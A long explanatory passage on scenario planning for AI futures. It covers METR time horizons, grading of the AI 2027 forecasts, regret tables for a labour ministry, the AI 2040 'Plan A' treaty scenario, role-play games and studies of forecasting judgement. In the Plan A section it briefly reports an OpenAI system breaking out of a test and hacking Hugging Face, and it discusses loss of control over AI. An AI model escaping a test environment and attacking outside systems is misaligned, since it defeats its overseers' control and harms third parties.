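METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI models can complete, were for years probably the most-watched signpost in AI. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate depends on seeing where a model begins to fail, so once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the test cannot show whether its true horizon is 20 hours or 200. A result of "at least 16 hours" is then about equally probable whether progress is steady or accelerating, so the likelihood ratio falls towards one and the result gives forecasters little reason to change their odds.

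The ministry could make the same mistake by tracking the share of insurers that use any AI, which might reach 100% in 2028 and stay there in both S2 and S4. The number of claims closed without a signature would have more room to rise.

METR's November report used a different measure, a combined index of scores on many tests, and included models that Anthropic had not released. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, and Mother Jones notes that companies decide whether groups like METR get access. A company may therefore stop supplying a signpost that a government's plans depend on.

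The AI Futures Project has also looked for replacements. It now gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median for August 2026 was 2. He expected the excess over 1 to double every five months, and thought a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI once uplift reached about 20. At that rate, it would take about 21 months to get from 2 to 20, because the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, a little over four doublings.

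Uplift, the new signpost, has no ceiling like METR's, but nobody can observe it directly, so its starting value is very uncertain. Lifland and colleagues mention a METR study that Kokotajlo used for a rough lower bound of 1.04, and a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the average answer was 4. The same calculation gives 13 months from a starting value of 4 and 44 months from 1.04.

### Marking old scenarios

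Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got it all right, with some exceptions. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. Critics call his forecasts too aggressive, but he dated both of those events too late. However, Scott Alexander, who gave this assessment, was his co-author on AI 2027. People also remember the 2021 scenario because it did well, and nobody has graded the ones that did badly and were forgotten.

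Lifland and Kokotajlo began a more systematic check of AI 2027 in February 2026. For each measurable prediction about 2025, they estimated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario's, with 1 meaning the same pace.

| | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
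| Valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure of about 65% is the average of the category scores. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do. That choice is reasonable, but it changes the grade by about 10 percentage points, as much as most of the news since then has.

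They then used the pace to shift the dates. AI 2027's rapid takeoff begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become about 32, which puts the start in late 2027. This assumes that events will keep following the scenario's path at the slower pace.

The July revision raised the pace to about 75%, and by August Lifland and colleagues put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging. They had dropped expired predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, one of the clearest misses. Dropping these makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it means the February and August figures are based on different sets of predictions. The biggest miss was now public concern about AI, which hadn't risen at all in the survey they had chosen, though they wondered whether they had picked the wrong one. China also hadn't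 merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does by mid-2026 in the scenario.

### Who does the marking

Some outside assessments have been no harsher than the authors' own. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged reality to be only about a month behind the scenario, though it looked at predictions for August 2025, which it acknowledged were the easiest to verify.

Second Thoughts argued, more damagingly, that the most important prediction was how much AI speeds up its own development (its "uplift"), and that the authors' own grade on this measure was 17%. Kokotajlo replied that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's start, and the critic corrected his post. The starting estimate matters because it can lower the grade even when uplift grows as much as predicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario has uplift rising from 1.30 to 1.60, while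 it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.35. The gain is the same, but measured from the scenario's starting point, uplift has risen by only 0.05 of the expected 0.30, or 17%. I'd still count the high starting point against the scenario, since a reader in 2025 would have believed it.

By November, however, the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario, on Lifland and colleagues' reading of METR's estimates. This figure and the earlier one don't measure quite the same thing, but a measure that can go from the scenario's worst result to ahead of schedule within a year is a poor basis for a confident grade in either direction.

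Forecasters who grade their own predictions can be too generous even when they are honest. The annual State of AI Report publishes predictions with a named event, a threshold and a deadline, and never edits the wording afterwards. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists two hits, five partial hits and three misses among its ten forecasts from 2025. The success rate is 20% without the partial hits and 70% with them. The graders publish a reason for every verdict and advise readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

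The most important claims also tend to be the last that anyone can check. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), an outside review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays on AI, leaves "AGI by 2027" open and an intelligence explosion in 2027–29 pending. A reader of Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading objected that nobody can yet grade a claim that a model is aligned, because there is no agreed measure of alignment. AI 2027 describes mostly steady improvement in its first two years and upheaval in its last. If the early predictions prove accurate, that gives some support to its authors' judgement, but it doesn't test their predictions of upheaval.

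### How a set ages

Britain's Government Office for Science did not write its AI scenarios as forecasts, but it still revised them. It developed the first version in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. An annex lists the changes.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Some of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | capability from 3 to 1 |
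| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | adoption from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge, with themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | safety from 4 to 1, global cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| none | Augmented Growth | new scenario |

The office reviewed its five uncertainties and broadly kept them, but rewrote every scenario. It dropped the name "AI Disappoints" for the mildest scenario because it now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive.

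The office measures each scale from the present, which makes scores from different years harder to compare. Slow Burn's drop from 2 to 1 on adoption, for example, doesn't mean the office expects less use of AI than it did in 2023.

The annex also explains how the set lost its only scenario in which AI is very capable but little used. The office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because both were about systems that escape human control, but the merged scenario did not keep the low level of use. Anyone who combines two scenarios should check whether the result has lost something that only one of them contained.

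Forecasts should be revised more often than scenarios. The AI Futures Project tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter. Scenarios have to stay the same for longer because several departments may be using them as a common starting point. The ministry could review its probabilities every three months and leave the scenarios themselves unchanged unless something invalidates them.

An event might settle one of the drivers. CFG included the 2024 American presidential election among its 25 original parameters, and voters decided it about three months after the project began. AI progress might also exceed what the mildest scenario describes, as it nearly did with AI Disappoints. If software already closed 60% of claims on its own in 2029, the ministry should drop S1 unless it can explain why that share would fall by 2032. Or events might start to resemble one of the eight combinations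 that have no story, in which case officials should write that story and probably drop another.

Whatever they change, they should keep an unaltered copy of the old scenarios, including the dates, probabilities and signs they chose, so that people can score them in 2032.

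## How is a policy tested against scenarios?

The ministry now has four scenarios and three options, and officials can test the options in two ways. They can take each option through every scenario and see how much they would lose by being wrong about the future, or they can take one option and try to write a single plausible story in which it works. An option can pass one test and fail the other. Waiting for better evidence, for instance, does well in S1, so it is easy to write a story in which it works, but it does badly in almost every other scenario.

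### Scores and regrets

For the first test, officials score each option from 0 to 10 in each scenario, where 10 means that former clerks are about as well off in 2032 as they were in 2027, at a reasonable cost. They then work out the regret, which is how much worse an option does in a scenario than the best option for that scenario:

regret = best score in the scenario − this option's score

The table gives invented scores, with the regrets in parentheses.

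| Option | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 6 (2) | 4 (3) | 9 (0) | 2 (5) | 5 |
| Wage insurance | 4 (4) | 7 (0) | 5 (4) | 7 (0) | 4 |
| Waiting | 8 (0) | 2 (5) | 4 (5) | 1 (6) | 6 |

A ministry that wants to limit its worst mistake should choose wage insurance, which never falls more than four points behind the best option. Wage insurance is robust in that sense, although it comes last in S1.

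Suppose a senior official thinks S4 is science fiction and removes it. The largest regrets become 3 for retraining, 4 for wage insurance and 5 for waiting, so retraining wins. The official has effectively chosen the policy without ever discussing retraining. People should therefore agree on which scenarios to include before anyone sees the scores.

The result is also fragile. If retraining scored 4 in S4 instead of 2, its largest regret would fall to 3 and it would win with all four scenarios included. Nobody can predict what will happen to clerks in 2032 precisely enough to tell a 2 from a 4. Officials should change each doubtful score by a point or two to see whether the ranking changes, then focus their research on the scores that change it.

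Minimising the largest regret has some stranger properties too:

- **It takes no account of likelihood.** S4 counts the same at 1% as at 50%. That is convenient when people can't agree on the odds, but it means one absurd scenario can decide the outcome. As a check, officials can weight the scores by the probabilities they gave earlier (20%, 30%, 15% and 10% for S1 to S4). Wage insurance still wins, with an average of 5.8 against 5.3 for retraining. If they hold the other three probabilities fixed, it keeps winning until S4 drops below 2%.
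- **It gives little weight to a future in which everything fails.** Suppose nobody at all is hiring in S4, so wage insurance pays almost no one and scores 2 instead of 7. All three options now do about equally badly there, the regrets nearly vanish, and retraining wins on the strength of the other scenarios. The grimmest version of S4 has the least influence on the choice. Officials should therefore look at the raw scores as well.
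- **An option nobody wants can change the winner.** Add a tax break for software that assists clerks, which scores 10 in S1 and 1 everywhere else. It's a terrible choice, but it raises the best score in S1, so the regret for wage insurance there goes from 4 to 6 and retraining wins.

The table is probably most useful for suggesting a better option. Retraining does badly in S4 because help comes too late, and wage insurance does badly in S1 and S3 because it spends money on people who would have coped. The ministry could run short courses now and build the payment system for wage insurance without switching it on. If that combination scored 6, 6, 7 and 5, its largest regret would be only 2. (These scores are invented as well, and officials tend to be generous to an option they have just thought of.)

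### "What happens next?"

The second test is scenario scrutiny, which the AI Futures Project proposed in October 2025. The group lists six weaknesses that a writer can expose by asking what happens next and whether each actor is following its incentives.

| Weakness | The group's example | A version at the ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Applause light, a slogan with no content | "Democratic, multinational" development of AGI | "No clerk left behind" |
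| Bad analogy | New machines created new jobs before, so re-skilling will work again. | Typists learned word processing, so clerks will learn whatever comes next. |
| Unexamined consequences | America wins the race to AGI, and nobody knows what it would do with its lead. | Retraining succeeds, and 30,000 new bookkeepers look for work in the same year. |
| Optimistic assumptions, often about incentives | Countries sign a safety agreement and don't look for ways out of it. | Insurers go on hiring juniors they don't need. |
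| Inconsistency | Two rivals agree to pause before either can check on the other. | Wage insurance starts in 2028 on a payment system due in 2030. |
| Missing what's important | Legal liability, while companies race to build AI they may not control | Redundancy advice, when employers have simply stopped hiring |

The liability example is the most contentious. The group imagines a company that must either keep using an AI system it doesn't trust or lose its lead to a Chinese rival two months behind, and argues that the threat of a lawsuit would not determine what the company does. Someone more worried about criminals misusing AI could reply that courts would still have time to act in the futures they have in mind. The group accepts this and agrees that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. Supporters of such a policy should instead find a scenario in which it makes a difference,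 then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to contrive the story to reach it.

### Retraining in S4

Retraining scored only 2 in S4, so an official who favours it tries to write a version of S4 in which it works. Outside processors displace 150,000 clerks by mid-2029, and the ministry offers them two-year courses in nursing and electrical work.

The colleges have 20,000 places a year. The first students start in September 2029 and the second group a year later, so by the end of 2032 only 40,000 people have qualified, or about 27% of those who lost their jobs.

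The official doubles the number of places, but the colleges struggle to staff the extra classes. Electricians earn more on building sites than in classrooms, and a college principal won't hire permanent staff for a scheme that the next budget could end. The official has to go back to 2027 and add five-year contracts with the colleges, including higher pay for instructors. With that change, 80,000 people qualify by 2032, and the other 70,000 need another source of income.

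On re-skilling, the AI Futures Project also asks whether there are enough manual jobs, and jobs where customers want a human, to absorb everybody. It then asks how soon AI researchers will solve robotics and automate the manual work too. If robots can wire a house by 2035, a woman who qualified as an electrician in 2032 after a two-year course will have only three years of work in the trade.

Retraining could help about half the displaced clerks in S4 if the ministry signed the contracts before it knew S4 was coming, but those contracts would waste money in S1. The official has not solved the problems with retraining, but she can now return to the regret table with better reasons for her scores.

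Writing a story in which a policy works is easy, since the writer controls all the characters. The AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. The client should insist on seeing one, but shouldn't award the contract just because it exists.

One reader objected that leaders do not always act rationally, and that a writer can allow only for the whims that come to mind. The reader imagined China's president insulting the American president on television, which might change American policy enormously without changing either country's interests. The reader wanted writers to assume rational behaviour only from governments that have reliably shown it.

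### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the largest application of the project's own test. *AI 2040* tells a year-by-year story in which the United States does what the project recommends. It presents the plan's adoption as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions, so critics can challenge either part separately.

In the story, AI companies are on course to fully automate AI research in 2030, but in 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains how two governments that distrust each other could keep such a deal. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides inspect. The post estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and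 that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The plan delays superintelligence by about ten years rather than fifty, partly because of that estimate and partly because arms agreements tend to collapse. During the delay, companies publish what they do in their research and training centres, but customers' conversations stay private. In the mid-2030s, governments keep AI at roughly the level of the best human experts and use it to learn how to make stronger systems safe.

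Plan A would not seem slow to a labour ministry, because only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. The rest live on a citizen's dividend that starts at $25,000 a year in 2033. For clerks, Plan A is much like S4, except that they receive an income.

The strangest part of the plan, a fail-safe, came from asking what would happen if the deal broke down. Governments would have kept building data centres in the meantime, so a new race would start with far more computing power than the old one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each new data centre would have a kill switch that the other side could use. As a cruder backup, the United States could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada. The rival could easily seize them there, and the owner would rather destroy them than let that happen. Kokotajlo hopes this would let the two countries destroy each other's chips without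 starting a world war.

How much this matters depends on how far research slows with less computing power, which the group doesn't know well. Kokotajlo guessed that a tenth of the computing power would make research about three times slower. In *Plan A*, a list of open questions by the scenario's lead author, Larsen (2026) estimates that the rapid final phase would go six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The two estimates may not refer to quite the same thing. If the effect compounds, a hundredfold difference in chips changes the speed ninefold on the first estimate and 36-fold on the second.

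Writing the scenario had already persuaded the group that work on verification technology should start sooner. Alexander thinks the technology is one or two years from being ready, so somebody would have to start by 2027 or 2028 for a deal in 2029. Publishing the scenario then exposed another problem, which is that almost nothing important happens in it before the treaty. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he regrets this. He now thinks serious US regulation would be easier to pass and would make a deal with China more likely.

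### The other four plans

The scenario compares Plan A with four alternatives, which Kokotajlo described to Lawfare roughly in order of speed.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | It races at full speed, which is the default. |
| C | It slows by a few months for safety but tries to stay ahead of China. |
| B | It slows down and also holds China back, through export controls or, at the extreme, sabotage and military strikes. |
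| A | It makes a verified deal and develops AI slowly and openly. |
| S | It agrees with China to shut frontier development down. |

The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Lawfare's host reported in August that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered the one for Plan D from 30% to 20%. The changes followed an incident in which an OpenAI system broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face.

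A recommendation can be worth making even if it is unlikely to be adopted, because its readers include people who could adopt it. They need to know how likely a good result is if they do. Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, and defends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Someone who thinks the risk under Plan D is only 5% should prefer Plan D.

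### Scrutiny of the scrutineers

Semafor's *View* says the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Alexander openly acknowledges that the authors chose to make America wise but required other countries to behave believably.

That is partly fair, because a recommendation has to leave its reader's choices free. The ministry does the same when it assumes that it will carry out its own retraining scheme. *Plan A* can recommend signing the deal, but the deal has to last from 2029 to 2040, and Americans elect a president in 2032 and again in 2036. The assumption that each new president will keep to the deal is closer to a prediction, so it needs a cause. *Plan A* answers that AI forecasting tools will help voters and politicians choose better, which Alexander calls an "excuse". In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi is less patient with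 people who say it will never happen, and tells critics to get to work on an alternative.

A reader of the announcement applied the incentives test to US politicians. If voters fear AI and dislike the AI companies, a candidate could win support by promising to nationalise the companies, which the reader thinks existing law would allow. The reader found no such takeover among the futures the scenario considers. This looks like a gap, since nationalisation could produce the concentration of power that the plan is supposed to prevent.

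The most effective criticism of Plan A was a small scenario. The plan relies partly on regulators to slow the discovery of better algorithms, and a commenter in a discussion with the AI Futures Project imagined how that might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method. Academics warn the American regulator that the company's model has improved for reasons they can't explain. The regulator has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they were concerned about a data centre harming fish. By the time it has talked to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Months later, the president must decide whether to threaten war over a worrying test score while also dealing with a conflict in the Middle East. The commenter concluded that regulators could slow progress by a factor of two at most, and preferred destroying the factories that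 make advanced chips.

One of the plan's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. He worried about cheating, because 100,000 hidden chips would give a much bigger advantage in a world that had destroyed the rest. Another commenter reported that Romeo Dean, also an author, had conceded on a podcast that the algorithmic slowdown has to rely on regulation, not on openness alone. That concession makes the story about the fish more damaging, because the story is about regulators.

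Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes the related complaint that the growing stock of chips is "dry tinder", because companies could quickly use them for dangerous research if the rules collapsed. The kill switches are meant to deal with this, but Larsen accepts that a version of the plan that limits chips instead of algorithms might be easier to enforce. Another critic, Richard Ngo, thinks the scenario strengthens the idea of a race with China, which nobody can win if they lose control of the AI. Kokotajlo said Ngo may be right.

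A critic who rejects a scenario's premise needs to show which parts of the plan depend on that premise. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, goes too far when he proposes dismissing the whole scenario because he finds its economic premise absurd. If the economy grew by 5% a year instead of doubling, the citizen's dividend would have to be far smaller, but the two governments could still count chips.

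Larsen wants supporters of rival plans, including Plan S and a joint international laboratory, to write scenarios as detailed as Plan A's. Until they do, Plan A is at a disadvantage because readers can see its awkward details but not those of its rivals.

### Letting someone else play the insurer

Someone writing a scenario alone decides what everyone does, and may unconsciously make opponents cooperative. Role-play exercises reduce this problem by giving each part to a different person. The AI Futures Project runs such exercises and values them because each player pursues the aims of the assigned role, which makes the characters in the story less likely to miss obvious moves.

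Intelligence Rising, the role-play in which people act as governments and AI companies, has the longest published record. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Races between players were destabilising, cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

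These findings fit Plan A fairly well. They suggest that a deal between rivals is not absurd and that Plan A's heavy emphasis on verification was justified. But the evidence is facilitators' observations of a game designed to make a race possible, and the players acted as governments for only a day, with no voters and nothing to lose. Games are better for finding moves a scenario's writer missed than for estimating how often real governments would make them.

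People also have to accept the result. Kokotajlo's example is the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one of the Japanese navy's rehearsals, the officer playing the Americans placed his fleet to the north and wrecked the attackers. The planners dismissed this because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming. In fact, the Americans knew about the attack and did much the same thing as the officer had.

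The ministry could test S4 in an afternoon by running it as a game. It would invite a claims director, a union official, a college principal and a finance ministry official to play their own jobs, and tell an ambitious consultant to win as many processing contracts as possible. In S4 as written, one insurer signs and its rivals follow within 18 months. If the claims director refuses every offer because she would still be liable for mistakes, S4 needs a better explanation of why insurers sign. If the finance official won't release money for wage insurance until unemployment has risen for a year, the policy's score of 7 in S4 is too high. Because one stubborn player can make any scenario look impossible, officials should run the game several times with different people.

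### Threat models and theories of victory

Role-play can show whether people would behave as a scenario describes, but officials also have to know what they are trying to prevent or achieve. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies scenarios for advanced AI, judges strategies using threat models, which describe paths to a catastrophe, and theories of victory, which describe how people avoid one. A strategy should block a step in a threat model or supply a step in a theory of victory.

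Plan A is a theory of victory, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that its authors worked from a list of five dangers. In order of priority, these were loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, the loss of jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons. The list makes trade-offs easier to see. For example, publishing research helps with the first two dangers, but one critic worried that people could use the published techniques to make existing open models dangerous.

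Convergence Analysis' *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (2024) compared cooperative development, a race for strategic advantage and a global moratorium. Its preferred strategy depended on assumptions about how soon transformative AI will arrive and how hard it will be to align. The comparison is a larger version of the ministry's regret table and has the same weakness, because the ranking relies on judgements about futures that nobody has seen.

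For the ministry, one threat model might be that a processing contract leads to mass dismissals, and then to missed mortgage payments before any help arrives. Wage insurance blocks the last step for people who find a lower-paid job. A second threat model might be that employers freeze hiring and a generation of young people never starts an office career. None of the three options blocks any step of that path, so the ministry's theory of victory needs an addition such as the subsidy for trainees.

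## Does scenario work improve judgement?

The ministry's officials have spent several months writing scenarios, scoring options and working out who would sign what. The finance ministry could fairly ask whether they chose any better than they would have after an afternoon with the default three scenarios. Experiments show that scenarios change people's judgements, but it is much less clear that they improve them, partly because many researchers measured how confident people felt rather than whether they were right.

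### Confidence went both ways

Scenario planners often claim that their method reduces overconfidence. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, tested this on MBA students, who forecast figures such as profit margins and market shares for strategic issues they had chosen. They gave a range for each forecast, and the ranges were wider after they had used scenarios. Schoemaker thinks another bias, the conjunction fallacy, counteracted their overconfidence, because it makes people take an extreme outcome seriously when it comes with a good story. But he had no control group, and the students may have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the question for longer.

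Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did use a control group, and their result seems to contradict his. Psychology undergraduates made forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate and the world's population five decades ahead. Those who saw one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who saw none.

Both results could be right, because the width of a range and confidence in a best guess are different things. A student who reads three stories about Chicago may realise that the murder rate could rise or fall further than she had thought, and also feel that she now has reasons for her best guess. The MBA students also knew more about their subject than the undergraduates did about theirs.

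Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same facts as gains or as losses. A minister with this bias might approve a plan if told that 80% of clerks will keep their jobs, but reject it if told that 20% will lose them. In their experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions and may have misjudged them.

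### Freight experts change their minds

Students have little at stake and few settled opinions. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) worked instead with people such as freight company owners, transport executives and government planners. American transport agencies had invited these participants to one-day workshops to help choose investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years.

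A few days before their workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one of three or four scenarios, within each type of employer. Groups spent the morning discussing their scenario and voting on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. After lunch, everybody saw all the scenarios and compared the votes. In two of the workshops, the experts answered the original questions again after both the morning and afternoon sessions.

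By the end of the workshop at an ocean port, the experts had changed 198 of 285 judgements (69%), counting changes in either the advice or the confidence behind it. Their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a state transport department, experts changed 55% of judgements, again with no clear overall shift in confidence.

The morning's results are more worrying than Phadnis and colleagues suggest. The researchers assigned scenarios to the experts at the port at random, so an expert's scenario was no evidence about which future was coming, but it still influenced her advice on what to build. When experts changed their minds about an investment that looked useful in their scenario, they became more favourable to it 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. When they changed their minds about one that looked wasteful, they became less favourable 69%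 of the time, compared with 53% for all changed judgements. A labour ministry that showed its advisers only S4 would probably get advice suited to S4.

The effect may be smaller than those figures imply, because the experts who changed their minds also cast the votes that decided whether an investment counted as useful or wasteful. There was also no control group, so nobody knows how many judgements would have changed anyway. People who rate their confidence on a seven-point scale twice in one week will often pick a different point the second time.

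Experts who had been most certain changed only about 36% of their judgements after the morning session, compared with an average of 56% at the state department and 71% at the port. So scenarios may have the least effect on the people who most need to doubt themselves. But the low figure may also arise because someone who is already certain and agrees with the scenario cannot become more certain.

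The result that matters most to the ministry came from the third workshop, held at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside and decide later.

| Strategy | Before | After seeing several scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Least flexible | 65% | 50% |
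| Second most flexible | 12% | 23% |
| Most flexible | 7% | 11% |

A shift like this would lead officials to build a payment system for wage insurance and leave it switched off. The evidence is weaker than the paper's statistics imply, though, because the test treated 351 answers from 27 people as if they were independent. The questionnaire also identified the more flexible strategies, and this may have hinted at the answer the organisers hoped for. A flexible strategy isn't always better, either. American engineers had given the country's roads a D, and an agency with failing roads may be right to start building.

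### Were people more accurate?

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the largest test of accuracy, which took place in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Volunteers were randomly assigned to about 45 minutes of scenario training, the same amount of probability training, or no training. The scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid incoherent stories. The volunteers then forecast events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date.

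Scenario training made people more accurate than no training, but probability training helped more. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, scenario training helped only early on. In the first week, teams with scenario training had a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.42 for untrained teams (0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible). Both scored 0.33 in the middle of a question's life, and in the last week the trained teams were slightly worse, at 0.24 against 0.22. Imagining more futures may help most before the news has ruled any out, but that is a guess from a few averages. For the second year, the researchers kept the most effective methods and dropped scenario training.

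These questions were open for about three months on average, so we can learn little from the result about forecasting as far ahead as 2032. The training also mixed several techniques, including identifying drivers and considering best and worst cases (Collins, *Better forecasting*), so we can't tell from the tournament which kind of scenario helped.

Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's researchers, had already found in a 2005 study of political experts that scenario exercises led people to raise their probabilities until the total for competing outcomes exceeded 100%. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, calls this a danger of open-mindedness in its summary. An official who reads the ministry's stories one at a time could easily make the same mistake, finding each convincing and giving them 40%, 35%, 30% and 25%, which adds up to 130%. The tournament's scenario training warned people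 about this error, and the ministry can catch it by adding up the numbers.

*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) came closest to testing the default three scenarios. In the experiment, 68 business students saw graphs of past demand for phones and tablets and forecast the next week's demand. Some also received a best case and a worst case for each product. Students without scenarios were off by 17 units on average, while students with scenarios were off by 23 or 24. Scenarios did not reduce overconfidence, and nearly all the students in every group underestimated how much demand could vary.

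The students seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest point on the graph and discounted the other. If last week's demand was high, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain it, and they forecast another high week. But the researchers had generated the graphs from random variation around a fixed average of 125, so one week's figure did not help predict the next. The test was rather harsh, since the scenarios contained no information about the outcome and could hardly have made anyone more accurate.

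Two related results also count against scenarios that differ only in how good they are. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Schnaars and Topol in which optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios made forecasters more confident but no more accurate. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people made forecasts that assumed a best or a worst case. Those who had also seen the opposite case made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. The ministry should watch for this when it fills in the regret table, because officials who have just read S1 may score retraining even lower in S4 than they otherwise would.

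### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring confidence. Confidence should fall in people who are too sure and rise in people who are not sure enough, so the average could stay the same whether both groups improved or neither did. Researchers need to know whether people were right as often as they expected to be, which would take 30 years to find out for a 30-year investment.

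How participants used the scenarios probably matters too. The students in Goodwin's experiment read short descriptions that someone else had written, while the tournament taught people to develop their own. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business simulation in which players could succeed only by abandoning a strategy that had worked before. Players who imagined several futures were more likely to switch, because the exercise helped them believe in a new strategy. The effect depended on how well they had been doing. If writing scenarios helps more than reading them, the ministry's officials will have gained more than the minister has. But these experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and time horizons, so the pattern is only suggestive.

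People who write their own scenarios can be biased too. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* summarises laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. Showing them a real but slanted view of the business environment beforehand could dramatically change the scenarios they developed. If the ministry had opened its workshop with a video about METR's November report, it might have ended up with two versions of S4 and no S1.

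### Success stories

Shell is the most often cited example. Its leaders had already rehearsed a disruption when the 1973 oil embargo came, as Abdelwahed and colleagues point out, but the effect on the company is harder to establish. Wack estimated that most of Shell's critical decision centres did not act on the scenarios. Having thought about a shortage may still have helped them react faster, or it may have made no difference.

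A researcher could compare the centres that acted with those that did not, but the centres that listened may have been better run and might have coped well with the embargo anyway. After oil prices rise, an oil company can also do well for reasons that have nothing to do with its planners. And the best-known account of what the planners achieved comes from the man who led them.

Such stories are even weaker evidence because people write articles about the successes and not about the other firms that used scenarios. By 1981, about 380 of the Fortune 1000 companies (38%) used scenario planning, according to a survey that Phadnis and colleagues cite. Suppose each wrote three scenarios, and each scenario had a 1% chance of closely resembling the next big shock to the firm's business. About 11 firms would then have a success story through luck alone.

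MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that a scenario about a deregulated, globalised market convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. This suggests that a scenario can change a decision, but not that the investment was a good one.

Comparing many firms avoids the problem of picking winners, but makes it hard to tell whether scenarios caused the better results. A 2001 study found that companies that used scenarios grew faster and were more profitable. As Phadnis and colleagues point out, strong companies may be more likely to have the time and money for scenario planning. Some firms also use scenarios in name only. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of climate scenarios at 24 large Australian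 companies, many of which treated them as a formality for their annual reports. A survey that counted those companies as users would reveal little about the effects of serious scenario work.

Chermack and colleagues' other case is NASA's Johnson Space Center. In 2005 a new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and a team developed three scenarios that allowed for private and foreign space programmes. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. Chermack and colleagues credit the exercise with later partnerships and a new post of chief technologist. The exercise may have helped, but private companies now fly astronauts, and NASA would have had to work with them anyway. The case is better evidence that leaders can reject a scenario because it doesn't resemble the past.

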